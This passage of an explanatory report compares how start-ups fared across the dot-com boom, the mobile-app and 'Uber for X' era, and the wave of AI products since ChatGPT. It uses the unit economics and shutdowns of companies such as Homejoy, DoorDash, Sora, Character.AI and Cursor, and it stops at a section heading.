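Chewy also followed Get Big Fast, in that it lost more than $1 billion between its 2016 and 2021 financial years. It reported its first annual profit for 2022, on sales of about $10 billion. It differed from Pets.com in three important ways: it sold goods for more than they cost, customers returned without further advertising, and its owners could wait more than a decade. Pets.com's investors gave up after two years, but waiting would probably have gained them little while the company sold goods for less than they cost.

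### Amazon's narrow escape

Amazon complicates the case against Get Big Fast, because it used the strategy and succeeded. It opened its online bookstore in 1995 and soon added music, toys, electronics and much else. It lost $720 million in 1999 and $1.4 billion in 2000, when its sales were $2.8 billion. In June 2000, Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within a year. Its shares fell from more than $100 in December 1999 to less than $6 in the fall of 2001.

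Amazon survived the crash partly through luck. In February 2000, a month before the NASDAQ peaked, it borrowed about $670 million by selling bonds in Europe. A few months later, investors would probably have demanded much harsher terms, if they had lent at all. Amazon ended the year with about $1.1 billion in cash and securities, and would have had less than half that without the bonds.

Amazon also changed how it operated. In January 2001 it announced that it would cut 1,300 jobs, about 15% of its staff. It had recently begun letting other sellers list goods beside its own, taking a fee on each sale without buying the stock. It also earned money by running the online stores of Toys "R" Us and Target, retailers it had expected to beat. Knowledge at Wharton describes much of online retail as the old catalog business in a new form, a kind of market where established companies usually have the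 advantage. Amazon's partnership with Target fits that description.

Amazon made its first quarterly profit, of about $5 million, at the end of 2001 and its first annual profit in 2003. At the end of 2005, its losses since its founding still exceeded its profits by about $2 billion. People who bought its shares at the December 1999 peak did not break even until 2009.

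## What became of the mobile apps and the "Uber for X" companies?

Apple opened the App Store on July 10, 2008, and iPhone and iPod touch owners had downloaded more than 10 million apps by the end of the first weekend, according to Apple's *iPhone App Store Downloads Top 10 Million in First Weekend* (2008). Developers paid Apple $99 a year and 30% of their sales, Cult of Mac reports. The store had about 500 apps on its first day and 2 million by early 2018, according to AppleInsider's *Apple details history of App Store on its 10th anniversary* (2018).

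Apple's "There's an app for that" commercials in 2009 listed small problems that an iPhone could solve. One app reported snow conditions on a mountain, and another helped drivers find where they had parked. Skiers could already read snow reports on a website, so the snow app only made an existing product more convenient. The parking app was a native product because it needed a device that traveled with its owner and could determine its location.

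### Most of the money went to a few apps

The researchers Rajiv Garg and Rahul Telang estimated in 2013 that the top paid iPhone app got about 150 times as many downloads as the one ranked 200th, which was still far ahead of most apps in the store. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that in the third quarter of 2019, the top 1% of publishers accounted for about 80% of new downloads and more than 90% of revenue on Apple's and Google's stores.

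Gartner (2014) forecast that through 2018 developers would consider fewer than one in 10,000 consumer apps a financial success. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 2 million apps in Apple's store in 2018 would have been financial successes. Gartner reasoned that good free apps had led customers to expect to pay nothing, and that many companies published apps for publicity or fun.

Gartner's forecast was probably much too pessimistic, even by its own figures, though it can't be tested directly because no one seems to have asked developers afterwards whether they were satisfied. Gartner estimated that about 90% of paid apps had fewer than 500 downloads and less than $1,250 in sales a day. The other 10% presumably earned more, which would be over $450,000 a year, although a studio with 20 employees might still call that a failure. Even if only 1% of apps were paid, that 10% would be 0.1% of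 all apps, ten times Gartner's figure. Gartner was right that most apps would earn little or nothing, but its exact figure looks like a guess.

### How many "Uber for X" companies survived

In March 2019, ten years after Uber began, Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic* examined what had happened to the companies that copied it, in an article that Nextgov reprinted as *The Servant Economy* (2019). He compiled a list of 105 American companies from published lists, the start-up database Crunchbase and old news coverage. Investors had put $7.4 billion into them.

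Madrigal found that, of 105 companies, 28 had closed, other companies had bought 19, and 53 were still operating but had not become very large. Four were worth more than $1 billion, and all four delivered food or other goods. (These categories add up to 104, so one company is missing.) Counting purchases as survival, as the main dot-com study did, about 73% had survived, compared with 48% of the dot-coms.

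The comparison makes the "Uber for X" companies look better than it should. The dot-com study started from pitches to one investor, so it included many obscure firms, whereas Madrigal could find only companies that had attracted some notice. He also described some of the 53 as barely functioning.

The four largest companies had raised about $1 billion each, which together made up more than half of the total. The others averaged roughly $34 million, about as much as Google had raised before it went public. Madrigal explained that opening in another city costs much more than adding servers, and that the ideas were easy to copy. His list had eight "Ubers for doctors" and five laundry services. To grow faster than its rivals, each company had to charge customers less and pay workers more, and investors covered the difference.

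His count came too early to settle the fate of many survivors, including some of the best known:

| Company | Service | Position in 2019 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | Restaurant meals | Worth more than $1 billion | Went public in 2020 and bought its British rival Deliveroo in 2025 |
| Instacart | Groceries | Worth more than $1 billion | Went public in 2023 at about $10 billion |
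| Grubhub | Restaurant meals | Worth more than $1 billion | Sold for $7.3 billion in 2021 and for $650 million in a deal completed in 2025 |
| Postmates | Meals and other goods | Worth more than $1 billion | Uber bought it for $2.65 billion in 2020 |
| Rover | Dog walking and sitting | Approaching $1 billion | The investment firm Blackstone bought it for about $2.3 billion in 2024 |
| Wag | Dog walking | Approaching $1 billion | Filed for bankruptcy in 2025 |
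| Blue Apron | Meal kits | Shares below $1 | The food company Wonder bought it for $103 million in 2023 |
| Waitr | Restaurant meals | Worth more than $600 million | Filed for bankruptcy in 2024 |

Six of these eight have been sold or gone bankrupt since Madrigal's count. The sales had very different results. Rover's buyer paid more than twice what the company had been worth in 2019, while Grubhub lost 91% of its value between its two sales. Even Instacart disappointed its later investors, who had valued it at about $39 billion in 2021, according to Meritech's *Instacart IPO* (2023).

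### Why Homejoy closed

Homejoy let customers book a home cleaning, often for the next day. Adora Cheung and her brother Aaron founded it in 2012, raised about $40 million and closed it in July 2015. Adora Cheung said the deciding factor was a set of lawsuits from cleaners who argued they were employees, not independent contractors. Uber faced similar lawsuits and survived. Fortune (2015) reported that Homejoy had also raised less money than it wanted and had to increase its original price of $20 an hour.

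The cost of winning customers was probably a bigger problem. According to *Homejoy*, a student's summary of press reports published by Harvard's D3, cleaning companies typically charged at least $85 for a two-and-a-half-hour visit, while Homejoy offered new customers one for $19. Discounts produced 75% of its bookings. By an outside analysis, a quarter of customers were still booking after one month, and fewer than a tenth after six.

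Some rough arithmetic suggests how much this mattered. Suppose a regular cleaning costs $80, of which the cleaner gets $60 and the company keeps $20. The company then loses $41 on a first cleaning sold for $19, or $4,100 on 100 new customers. Suppose also that the number still booking falls steadily from 25 to 10 over the next five months, and that each books every two weeks. They will buy about 190 cleanings, which earn the company $3,800. After six months it is still $300 behind, before paying for advertising, staff or refunds. If customers book once a month instead, the company recovers less than half of the $4,100.

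Kavin Stewart, Homejoy's vice president of product from 2013 to 2015, gave a similar account to Asplund, in *Kavin Stewart, Partner at Tribe Capital, on Reddit's 10x opportunity*. Homejoy spent more to win a customer than it earned back from one cleaning, and many customers wanted only one. Stewart thought the company should have withdrawn from some cities until each cleaning made money. Instead it expanded to more than 30 cities, including London and Berlin.

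### Why Instacart and DoorDash lasted

Instacart also lost money on each order at first, about $14 in 2015, according to Alexandre's *Unpacking Instacart's IPO*. By 2022 it was making $7 per order. According to its 2023 prospectus, the average order was $110, and customers and grocers paid $16 in fees on it. Instacart kept about $7 of those fees after discounts and paying the person who did the shopping. Food brands paid another $3 per order to advertise in the app, and costs such as card processing and insurance took $3.

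A loyal cleaning customer could be worth more than an Instacart customer. In the example above, $20 every two weeks comes to $520 a year, while an Instacart customer who places two orders a month brings in about $170 a year. But people buy groceries often, and Instacart's customers seem to have formed a habit. Those who ordered in a given month placed about 2.1 orders that month in their first year as customers and 3.9 by their sixth.

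This figure leaves out everyone who stopped ordering, and a group's average rises when the people who order least leave. A better measure is the total spending of everyone who joined in a particular year. The 2017 group's total tripled by its fourth year, but that also overstates the habit. Most of the group joined partway through 2017, so their first year was incomplete, and the fourth year was 2020, when the pandemic kept people out of shops. The 2020 group's total fell in both of the next two years. Even so, this is a much better record than Homejoy's.

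Instacart says that it spent little on marketing before 2021, by which time its orders had become more profitable, and that most new customers came without marketing. But losing $14 an order was also a way of spending money to attract customers. Meritech reports that Instacart spent $625 million on attracting customers in 2022, or about $2.40 per order.

DoorDash looked much more like a company following Get Big Fast. It lost $204.5 million on 83.3 million orders in 2018, or about $2.45 an order, according to a draft filing. It spent $776 million on marketing in 2019, including $182 million on promotions, according to Modern Retail (2020). Its share of American meal delivery rose from 17% in January 2018 to 50% in October 2020. By then existing customers accounted for 85% of the value of its orders, up from 77% a year earlier, so the promotions had brought in people who kept ordering.

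Profits took much longer. Fortune (2020) reported that DoorDash lost $149 million in the first nine months of 2020, when people were stuck at home, and made money in only one of those three quarters. Its first full year of profit was 2024. DoorDash's *Q1 2026 Earnings Press Release* (2026) reports a profit of $184 million on 933 million orders in the first three months of 2026, or about 20 cents an order. A smaller company with the same profit per order would struggle to pay its programmers.

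Prices rose across the industry once investors became less generous around 2016. An article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Uber-Style Servant Economy* describes companies raising prices to make money on each order. It also reports that an investor called services that people needed rarely and valued little "a trap". Uber could raise its fares because many riders had no equally convenient alternative. It lost $8.6 billion from operations in 2019, when it handled 6.9 billion trips and deliveries. In 2023 it handled 9.4 billion and made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion.

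### Did customers and workers cut out the company?

Homejoy's regular customers had a reason to leave too. A cleaner learns where things go and which rooms matter, so the customer wants the same person again, and the two can avoid the commission by arranging visits directly. Stewart said this left Homejoy with one-off customers who lost it money and regular ones who might bypass it. Riders, by contrast, want the nearest car and seldom care who drives it. Restaurant customers like variety, as a former Grubhub employee told First Round Review, so they have a reason to return to an app that lists many restaurants.

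The evidence on how often people cut out the company is mixed. Astashkina, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *A Disquieting Lack of Evidence for Disintermediation in a Home-Cleaning Platform*, studied a Moscow cleaning app that took 20% to 40% of each payment and tracked how far cleaners' phones were from homes they had worked in. On days with a booked job, cleaners came within 500 meters of the home about 88% of the time, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Wants to Ditch the Middleman. Or Do They?* (2024). After their last booking there, they came that close only about 2% of the time, slightly less often than on days off between bookings. Astashkina and colleagues concluded that at most one working relationship in 83 moved off the app.

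Karacaoglu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a study of a European cleaning service. About 66% of customers left after a typical cleaning, but 74% left after a cleaner's final job for the service. The researchers inferred that departing cleaners took customers with them, and estimated that the service would otherwise have had 24% more cleanings.

Both studies could be right. The Moscow data can't show much about cleaners who deleted the app when they left, the ones most likely to have taken customers with them. Commissions also matter. *Platform Leakage* reports that detected off-platform deals on a delivery service doubled when the service started charging drivers a commission. Homejoy probably lost some of its best customers to direct dealing, but that can't explain the far larger number who tried the service only once, at $19.

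### When Apple built the feature itself

Torch apps were among the simplest products in the App Store. The first ones turned the screen white, and developers switched to the camera flash after Apple added one to the iPhone in 2010. In September 2013 Apple put a torch button on a panel that users could open from the lock screen. The button was free, already installed and quicker to reach than any app.

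Absorption happens when a platform adds a smaller company's main feature to its own product. Apple users have called this "sherlocking" since 2002, when Apple's search program Sherlock added many of the features of Watson, a small company's program. Torch apps were especially easy to absorb because they held no data their users would miss and worked no better when users' friends had them too.

Apple sometimes bought the product instead. It acquired the weather app Dark Sky in 2020, moved the app's features into Apple Weather and closed the original at the end of 2022. Platform owners can also restrict rival apps. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps for limiting screen time after it introduced its own tool in 2018. Apple said those apps had put users' privacy at risk.

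Many apps survived direct competition from Apple. Apple launched iMessage in 2011, and three years later Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for the messaging app WhatsApp. WhatsApp worked on every major kind of phone, while iMessage worked only on Apple's devices, and users were unlikely to leave an app their friends used.

Wen Wen and Feng Zhu found that when Google seemed likely to enter a category of apps on Android, its phone software, developers updated their threatened apps less, raised those apps' prices and put more effort into other apps. Jens Foerderer and colleagues found that photography apps released more major updates after Google launched Google Photos in 2015, perhaps because the launch made people more interested in such apps. So when a platform owner builds its own version of an app, it doesn't always destroy the market for similar apps. Model providers can now build their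 own versions of AI start-ups' products in the same way.

### How Facebook caught up

Facebook was designed as a website for computers, and when it went public in 2012, it warned investors that it earned almost nothing from people who used it on phones. Its shares sold for $38 in May and fell below $18 in September. This gave newer companies reason to hope they could compete with it on phones.

Part of the problem was that Facebook's iPhone app mostly displayed web pages, which made it slow. In August 2012 the company released a version rewritten for the iPhone, and the next month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that relying so heavily on web technology had been its biggest mistake. Facebook also began putting ads among friends' posts on phones. Mobile ads made up 23% of its advertising revenue in the last quarter of 2012 and 53% a year later.

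Facebook already had about a billion users, the connections between them and many advertisers. A new competitor would have needed all three, while Facebook needed a better app and a place to put advertisements. It had less success inventing products for the phone's camera. In April 2012 it agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees, for $1 billion, and two years later it closed its own camera app. But in 2016 Instagram copied Snapchat's format of photo and video posts that disappear after a day, and within a year Instagram's version had more daily users than Snapchat.

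Some established companies declined even though they already had many users. Zynga, which made popular games that people played on Facebook's website, paid about $180 million in 2012 for the maker of the hit phone game *Draw Something* and closed the studio the following year. Zynga's annual revenue fell from $1.28 billion in 2012 to $690 million in 2014, as players moved to phones and to other companies' games.

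### Did apps that needed the phone do better?

Uber and Instagram would have worked much less well on a desktop computer, and each grew from a startup into a giant business. Apps from banks, airlines and shops mostly moved existing services onto a smaller screen. Many were very useful, but they mainly benefited companies that already had the customers.

Apps that needed the phone could still fail, however. Color, which used the phone's camera and location to share photographs among people near one another, raised $41 million before its launch in 2011 and closed the following year. Quibi made short, expensive television programs that viewers could watch with the phone held upright or sideways. It raised $1.75 billion and shut down in 2020, about eight months after it launched.

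No large study seems to have sorted apps by whether they depended on the phone's hardware and then followed both groups. The comparison therefore rests on examples, and people remember successes like Instagram much better than failures like Color. Madrigal's list is the closest substitute for such a study. Most of its companies used phones in much the same way, to match a customer with a nearby worker, yet their results ranged from closure within three years to DoorDash's 933 million orders in a quarter. Among these companies, how often people needed the service seems to have mattered more than how well it used the phone.

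## What has happened so far to products that are "X, but with AI"?

Hundreds of AI products have closed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet people are using and paying for AI products more than ever. Phone users downloaded generative AI apps 3.8 billion times in 2025, double the 2024 total, and spent more than $5 billion in them, nearly triple the 2024 total, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*.

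Some sellers lost their customers to a model provider that offered the same thing. Others couldn't cover the cost of running their models, faced lawsuits, or built something few people wanted. Most had more than one of these problems. Founders' explanations may be unreliable, because it is easier to tell investors that OpenAI copied the product than to admit that customers wouldn't pay enough for it.

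### When the model provider offers the same thing

Jasper, a writing tool for marketers, was an early wrapper, a product that relies on another company's model for its main function and provides its own interface. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write advertisements and blog posts, and investors valued it at $1.5 billion in October 2022. The next month, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do much the same job for free.

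Getting good copy out of GPT-3 took some skill, and Jasper's templates supplied that skill. Wallstreetcn describes this kind of business as charging to translate what a model can do into what a customer can do with it. ChatGPT let people ask in their own words, so they needed much less of this help. In 2023 Jasper laid off staff, lowered its valuation and replaced its chief executive, and it later turned to software that helps large companies run their marketing. Jasper stayed in business, so the main losers were probably the investors who bought in at the 2022 price.

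Search start-ups had the same problem. Phind was an AI search engine for programmers that answered questions with code and links to its sources. According to NeuronFeed, it raised $10.4 million in a round dated December 3, 2025, led by Bessemer Venture Partners. On January 16, 2026, Phind announced that it was closing, and users had two weeks to export their chat histories. According to the *Phind* entry in the AI tool directory ToolDirectory.AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had added web search and coding help to their main products.

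That change was not sudden. 象先志 (2026), in *AI这一年，倒下的APP们*, notes that by February 2025 ChatGPT offered web search without an account to everyone in the countries it served. Phind's investors invested ten months later, so they either thought programmers would pay for something better or expected the company to change direction.

Standalone search was a hard business even before chatbots could do it well. Neeva, an ad-free search engine founded by two former Google executives, added AI-written answers in early 2023 and closed its consumer product that May. PYMNTS's *Google Challenger Neeva Focuses on AI With ‘No Path’ for Consumer Search* reports that its founders wrote that it was difficult to persuade people to try a new search engine. Perplexity, another AI search company, reportedly raised money at a $20 billion valuation in September 2025, so competition from model providers had not driven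 investors away from the whole category.

Relay is a less clear case than it first appears. Jacob Bank, a former Google product manager, launched it in 2021 as a rival to Zapier, which connects office programs so that, for example, a signed contract automatically starts the setup of a new customer's account. Relay added AI to do some of the steps. It announced its closure in July 2026 and cut off paying customers on September 14. By then Bank had rejoined Google as a vice president working on the Chrome browser, a move he called "an ideal opportunity" to bring such tools to far more people, according to Ghanaian Times' *AI automation startup Relay shuts down, staff joins Google’s Chrome team* (2026).

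Сизов (2026), in *Кладовище проектів штучного інтелекту поступово збільшується*, a survey of failed AI projects, attributes Relay's closure to OpenAI, Google and other large companies building similar automation into their own tools. Nico, in *Another Agent Down*, an issue of the start-up newsletter Failory, emphasizes price more. Relay had raised $8.2 million and had nine employees. It had about 1,000 paying customers, and a typical business paid $100 to $200 a month. If all 1,000 paid that much, revenue was between $1.2 million and $2.4 million a year. Nine employees at an assumed $200,000 each, including taxes and benefits, would cost $1.8 million a year. Relay also had to pay for AI models and maintain connections to more than 200 other programs, and any connection could break when the program's owner changed something.

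So Relay was probably close to break-even at best, even without Google. But the two explanations are connected, because Relay could hardly raise its prices while larger companies were adding similar features to programs its customers already had.

### When companies absorb their own products

OpenAI has also closed separate products of its own and moved their features into ChatGPT. In October 2025 it launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, at first only for Macs. Fewer than 5% of ChatGPT users had visited the download page, according to an estimate by the research firm Yipit in a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025). OpenAI closed Atlas on August 9, 2026.

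*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT desktop app now has a browser that can log into accounts and download files, and that agents can use a second browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said it had built these features on what it learned from Atlas users. *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (Bonifacic, 2026) argues that OpenAI had only changed its strategy. OpenAI had also merged Operator, an agent that filled in forms and placed orders on websites, into ChatGPT in July 2025, after releasing it that January.

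Google made a similar change in May 2026, when it closed Project Mariner, an experimental agent that used a web browser, and moved its features into Gemini. These products failed in the sense that their makers stopped offering them, but many more people can now use their features.

Moving everything into one app has risks too. In July 2026 OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT around separate modes for chatting, coding and office work. Users complained that it was confusing, and OpenAI soon restored the old layout, according to Сизов.

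Sometimes a company's own AI agent makes one of its other products unnecessary. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, closed its email program, Notion Mail, in September 2026 after about 17 months. The company said it closed the program because more than half of its users managed their email through Notion's agent, without opening the inbox.

Small companies have fewer resources to keep going when a product struggles. Ollie, an assistant that gathered a family's school messages, calendars and to-do lists, launched in June 2026 and announced in October that it would close on November 6. Its chief executive, Bill Lennon, said the company had failed to stand out, grow and raise enough money.

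### When users cost more than they pay

OpenAI launched the Sora app at the end of September 2025. Users typed a description, Sora made a short video from it, and other people could scroll through the results as they do on TikTok. The app reached the top of the American App Store within days. On March 24, 2026, five days after adding an editing tool, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app and website were due to close on April 26, and developers' access was due to end on September 24, according to TechInformed (2026).

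Downloads of Sora had been falling for months, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it cost about $1 million a day to run. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that users had spent about $2.1 million in the app since its launch, enough to cover about two days of running costs.

OpenAI could have afforded to subsidize Sora for longer, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it needed the computing power for new models. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had told employees the week before that they would pause "side quests" and focus on coding and business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Chips used to make free videos can't be used at the same time to write code for paying companies, so a video app has to earn more from them than a coding tool would. Axios adds that closing Sora also removed a source of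 copyright complaints and unauthorized videos of public figures before a possible IPO.

Large Chinese companies also became less willing to spend money to attract users. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2026 that its chatbot Yuanbao had fallen short of early expectations and that the company had sharply cut spending on it. Tencent's total capital spending that quarter was more than six times that of a year earlier. Alibaba reduced marketing for its Qwen app, and ByteDance reportedly cut advertising for its chatbot Doubao because answering users' questions was expensive.

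Yupp's website showed people answers from several AI models and rewarded them for saying which was best. Yupp hoped AI companies would value the ratings. It raised $33 million in a round led by Chris Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund and attracted 1.3 million users in less than a year, but it had no business that could support it, and it announced its closure in March 2026. The founders said that models had improved quickly and that people were moving from chatting to agents that use tools, which made ratings of chat answers less useful.

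Yupp's users got free access to AI models and sometimes earned money, so the number of users was poor evidence that anyone would pay. The paying customers would have been a small number of AI companies. Demand for Homejoy's $19 cleanings had been similarly misleading, because the price attracted people who wanted the discount more than the service.

### Character.AI: high costs and lawsuits

Character.AI let people chat with bots that imitated celebrities and fictional characters. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021, and in 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire the founders. On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a firm keep operating while a court supervises its debts or sale.

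Character.AI's bankruptcy papers contain unusually detailed figures for an AI start-up. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes these figures from 404 Media's report on a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams.

| | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | $7.0 million |
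| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Revenue in its best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Character.AI roughly halved its computing bill by renting cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own. It also added advertisements in 2025 and in-app purchases in 2026. Yet even its best month's revenue, about 27 cents per user, would not have covered its computing bill. That bill was about 50 cents per user each month, based on the roughly 20 million monthly users it reported in 2025.

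The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and self-harm. In late 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats, and in early 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

Legal trouble probably hastened Character.ai's collapse, but it was not the only cause. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems, and the figures support that. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak, computing and staff would have cost about $4 million a month more than the company earned, before legal fees. But the two problems are hard to separate completely, since excluding teenagers must also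 have reduced the company's users and advertising.

Owning its models did not protect Character.AI. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that the company and its investors had promoted this as an advantage, because users' conversations could help improve the models. Building models was also one of the company's largest costs, and it stopped doing so after the Google deal.

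In early December Character.AI chose a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, for its app, brand and models. The bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had earlier demanded that the company stop using its characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's technology. A court hearing on both sales is due on December 7 and 8. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general objected to transferring users' chats without stronger privacy protections. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts of people under 18 will go to the buyer.

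If the court approves the sale, people will still be able to use Character.AI. It would still count as an exit by the main dot-com study's definition, because the sale came after the bankruptcy filing. The 2023 investors may have done well, though, since Google's deal reportedly bought out shareholders at about two and a half times the 2023 valuation.

Other companies that offered emotional support also closed. Woebot, a mental health chatbot whose maker had raised more than $100 million, shut down in 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Yara AI, an AI therapist, closed because its founder had come to believe it was dangerous, according to *Afraid of What He Built* (Nico, 2025). But demand for companionship was growing. Companion apps on phones earned $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times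 as much as three years earlier, according to *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (PYMNTS, 2026).

### The Humane AI Pin

Two former Apple employees, Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, founded Humane and raised about $230 million to build the AI Pin, a small device that clipped to the wearer's clothes. It answered spoken questions aloud or projected text onto the wearer's palm, and Humane hoped it would lead people to look at their phones less. It went on sale in April 2024 for $699, plus $24 a month.

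Reviewers found Humane's AI Pin slow, often wrong and prone to overheating. Press reports in summer 2024 put orders at about 10,000, a tenth of what Humane had hoped to sell in the first year. *The Verge* reported that customers returned more pins than they bought between May and August. Humane also told owners to stop using the charging case because its battery could catch fire. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of the company's assets for $116 million, and the pins stopped working ten days later.

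Better engineering might not have saved the pin. It cost nearly $1,000 in its first year, and almost everyone who might buy one already had a phone that could run a chatbot. Like the factory owner whose steam engine still worked, they had little reason to switch. The glasses that Meta makes with EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban, put a camera and an AI assistant into something people already wore. EssilorLuxottica said it sold two million pairs between late 2023 and early 2025.

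### Chegg, where the customers left for a chatbot

Chegg, an established company, sold college students homework help for $14.95 a month, according to *Prompt Disruption* in Petition, a newsletter on companies in financial trouble. Start-ups selling "X, but with AI" fear that the established seller of X will add AI itself, and Chegg did so in April 2023, when it announced CheggMate, a tutor built with OpenAI's GPT-4.

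Adding AI didn't help Chegg much. Two weeks after it announced its AI product, its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said students' interest in ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers, and the shares lost almost half their value in a day. Google then began putting AI-written answers above its search results, where many students had found Chegg. In the first quarter of 2026 Chegg's revenue was $63.3 million, 48% less than a year earlier. It has cut much of its staff and now concentrates on teaching job skills.

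Chegg's difficulties started earlier. Its shares halved in November 2021, when college enrollment was weak and the pandemic's boost to online learning was fading. But those problems can't easily explain why revenue halved in a single year more than four years later. Students had turned to general chatbots to do their homework, rather than to a better homework website.

Chegg's main asset was a huge library of worked answers, which lost much of its value once a model could write a new answer to almost any question. Being able to add AI to X protects an established company only if customers still need X.

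### Why the lists of dead AI tools give no failure rate

Several websites list discontinued AI products. Dang.ai, a directory of AI tools, had marked 1,895 as discontinued by November 20, 2026. 象先志 warns that this is not a count of failed companies. The entries are tools and services, and some have merged into other products or changed their names. Such a total can also combine start-ups that ran out of money with products withdrawn by companies still in business. In one of the article's examples, ByteDance will withdraw the enterprise version of Coze, its tool for building agents, by the end of 2027, although it leads its market with a 19.3% share. The company is still planning what to sell business customers next.

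ToolDirectory.AI's "AI Graveyard" separates the causes somewhat better. According to Boing Boing's *AI Graveyard*, it had 142 entries in the spring of 2026, of which 19 (13%) were announced closures, 62 were acquisitions and 61 were websites that no longer worked. Some of the acquired products were still available. On May 17 the site's own reviewer gave different totals of 95 closures and 101 acquisitions in *AI tools that died (or got acquired) in 2025–2026* (Weiss, 2026).

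Dead websites are a reasonable sign of failure, and the dot-com researchers also used them, though they checked more carefully. Some entries in *AI tools that shut down* are based on little more than an error message at the site's address, which could also mean that the product has moved to a new address.

Like the counts of start-up shutdowns, these lists leave out everything that is still running. Even if all 1,895 of Dang.ai's entries were real closures, they would be 9% of 20,000 tools or 38% of 5,000. Losing 38% over three years would mean an exit rate of about 15% a year, close to the dot-coms' 14%, but losing 38% in one year would be far higher than the rate for any of the older industries in the dot-com study. Finding the real rate would require choosing a group of AI companies at the start, including obscure ones, and following all of them. Surveys of AI projects that companies abandoned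 internally measure something different, and a later section covers them.

### What grew in the same period

App spending has grown, but that doesn't show that start-ups are doing well. Sensor Tower's totals include the model providers' own apps, such as ChatGPT, and leave out subscriptions bought on websites. Established products have also gained from AI. CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, has more than 800 million monthly users, and its most popular features include background removal and automatic captions, which use AI to make editing quicker.

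Some gains are much less visible. 象先志 describes a small Chinese maker of electrical connectors that turned down an AI inspection system priced at 800,000 yuan (about $110,000). In 2025 it bought one based on an adapted large model for 200,000 yuan and had it working in two weeks. This is an existing kind of product at a lower price, and few people would have heard if the seller had failed. One unnamed factory doesn't show how common such successes are.

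Coding tools have grown fastest of all. Companies usually report their annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Tool | Maker | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Anysphere, a start-up | More than $500 million in June 2025, more than $2 billion in February 2026 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic, a model provider | More than $1 billion in late 2025, more than $2.5 billion in February 2026 |
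| Lovable | Lovable, a start-up | More than $200 million in November 2025 |

Growth this fast makes the February figures a poor guide to December. Annualized revenue can also overstate what a company with high customer turnover will earn, because it is calculated as if everyone who paid last month will pay for a year. This is somewhat less of a problem for Cursor, since business customers, who tend to stay longer, provided about 60% of its revenue by early 2026.

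Cursor is a program for writing software in which AI suggests, writes and edits the code. It began as a wrapper around other companies' models, and Anthropic now both sells it models and competes with it. Like Jasper, it depends on a rival for part of its product. But programmers do their daily work inside Cursor, while marketers who used Jasper could copy text from any chatbot.

Paying for models has been harder than winning customers. A long task in which an agent reads many files and tries several solutions uses far more computing than a short question, and Cursor has said the hardest requests can cost ten times as much as simple ones. In June 2025 it changed its $20 monthly plan to include $20 of use of the best models, at the model providers' prices. To reduce what it pays other companies, it also built its own model by adapting Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model.

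TechCrunch reported in April 2026 that Cursor had only recently begun to charge more than it spent on running the product, and that it still lost money on individual subscribers. Windsurf, a competitor, had lost so much on its users that its founders looked for a buyer. OpenAI agreed to pay about $3 billion for it in 2025, but the deal fell through. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and license its technology, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company a few days later.

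Cursor's investors were far more optimistic, valuing it at $29.3 billion in November 2025. In April 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with the model provider xAI, secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue in February.

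## What did the survivors have that the others lacked?

Internet companies tended to last longer if an established company owned them or if they had applied for patents on their technology. Those that went public usually became profitable within a year, if they ever did. These patterns come from studies of hundreds of companies, including ones that closed. It is too early for similar studies of AI start-ups, so the evidence on them is mostly figures from investors and software vendors.

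Looking only at what the survivors had in common, as people often do, is misleading when the failures had it too. Suppose 900 start-ups spend heavily on growth and 100 grow carefully, and that nine of the heavy spenders and three of the careful ones become large. Someone who studied only the large companies would see that three-quarters of them spent heavily and would recommend doing the same, even though the careful start-ups were three times as likely to become large (3% versus 1%).

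The studies below mostly avoid this mistake, but they can't prove that a feature caused survival, because firms didn't get patents or parent companies at random.

### Experience in a neighboring industry

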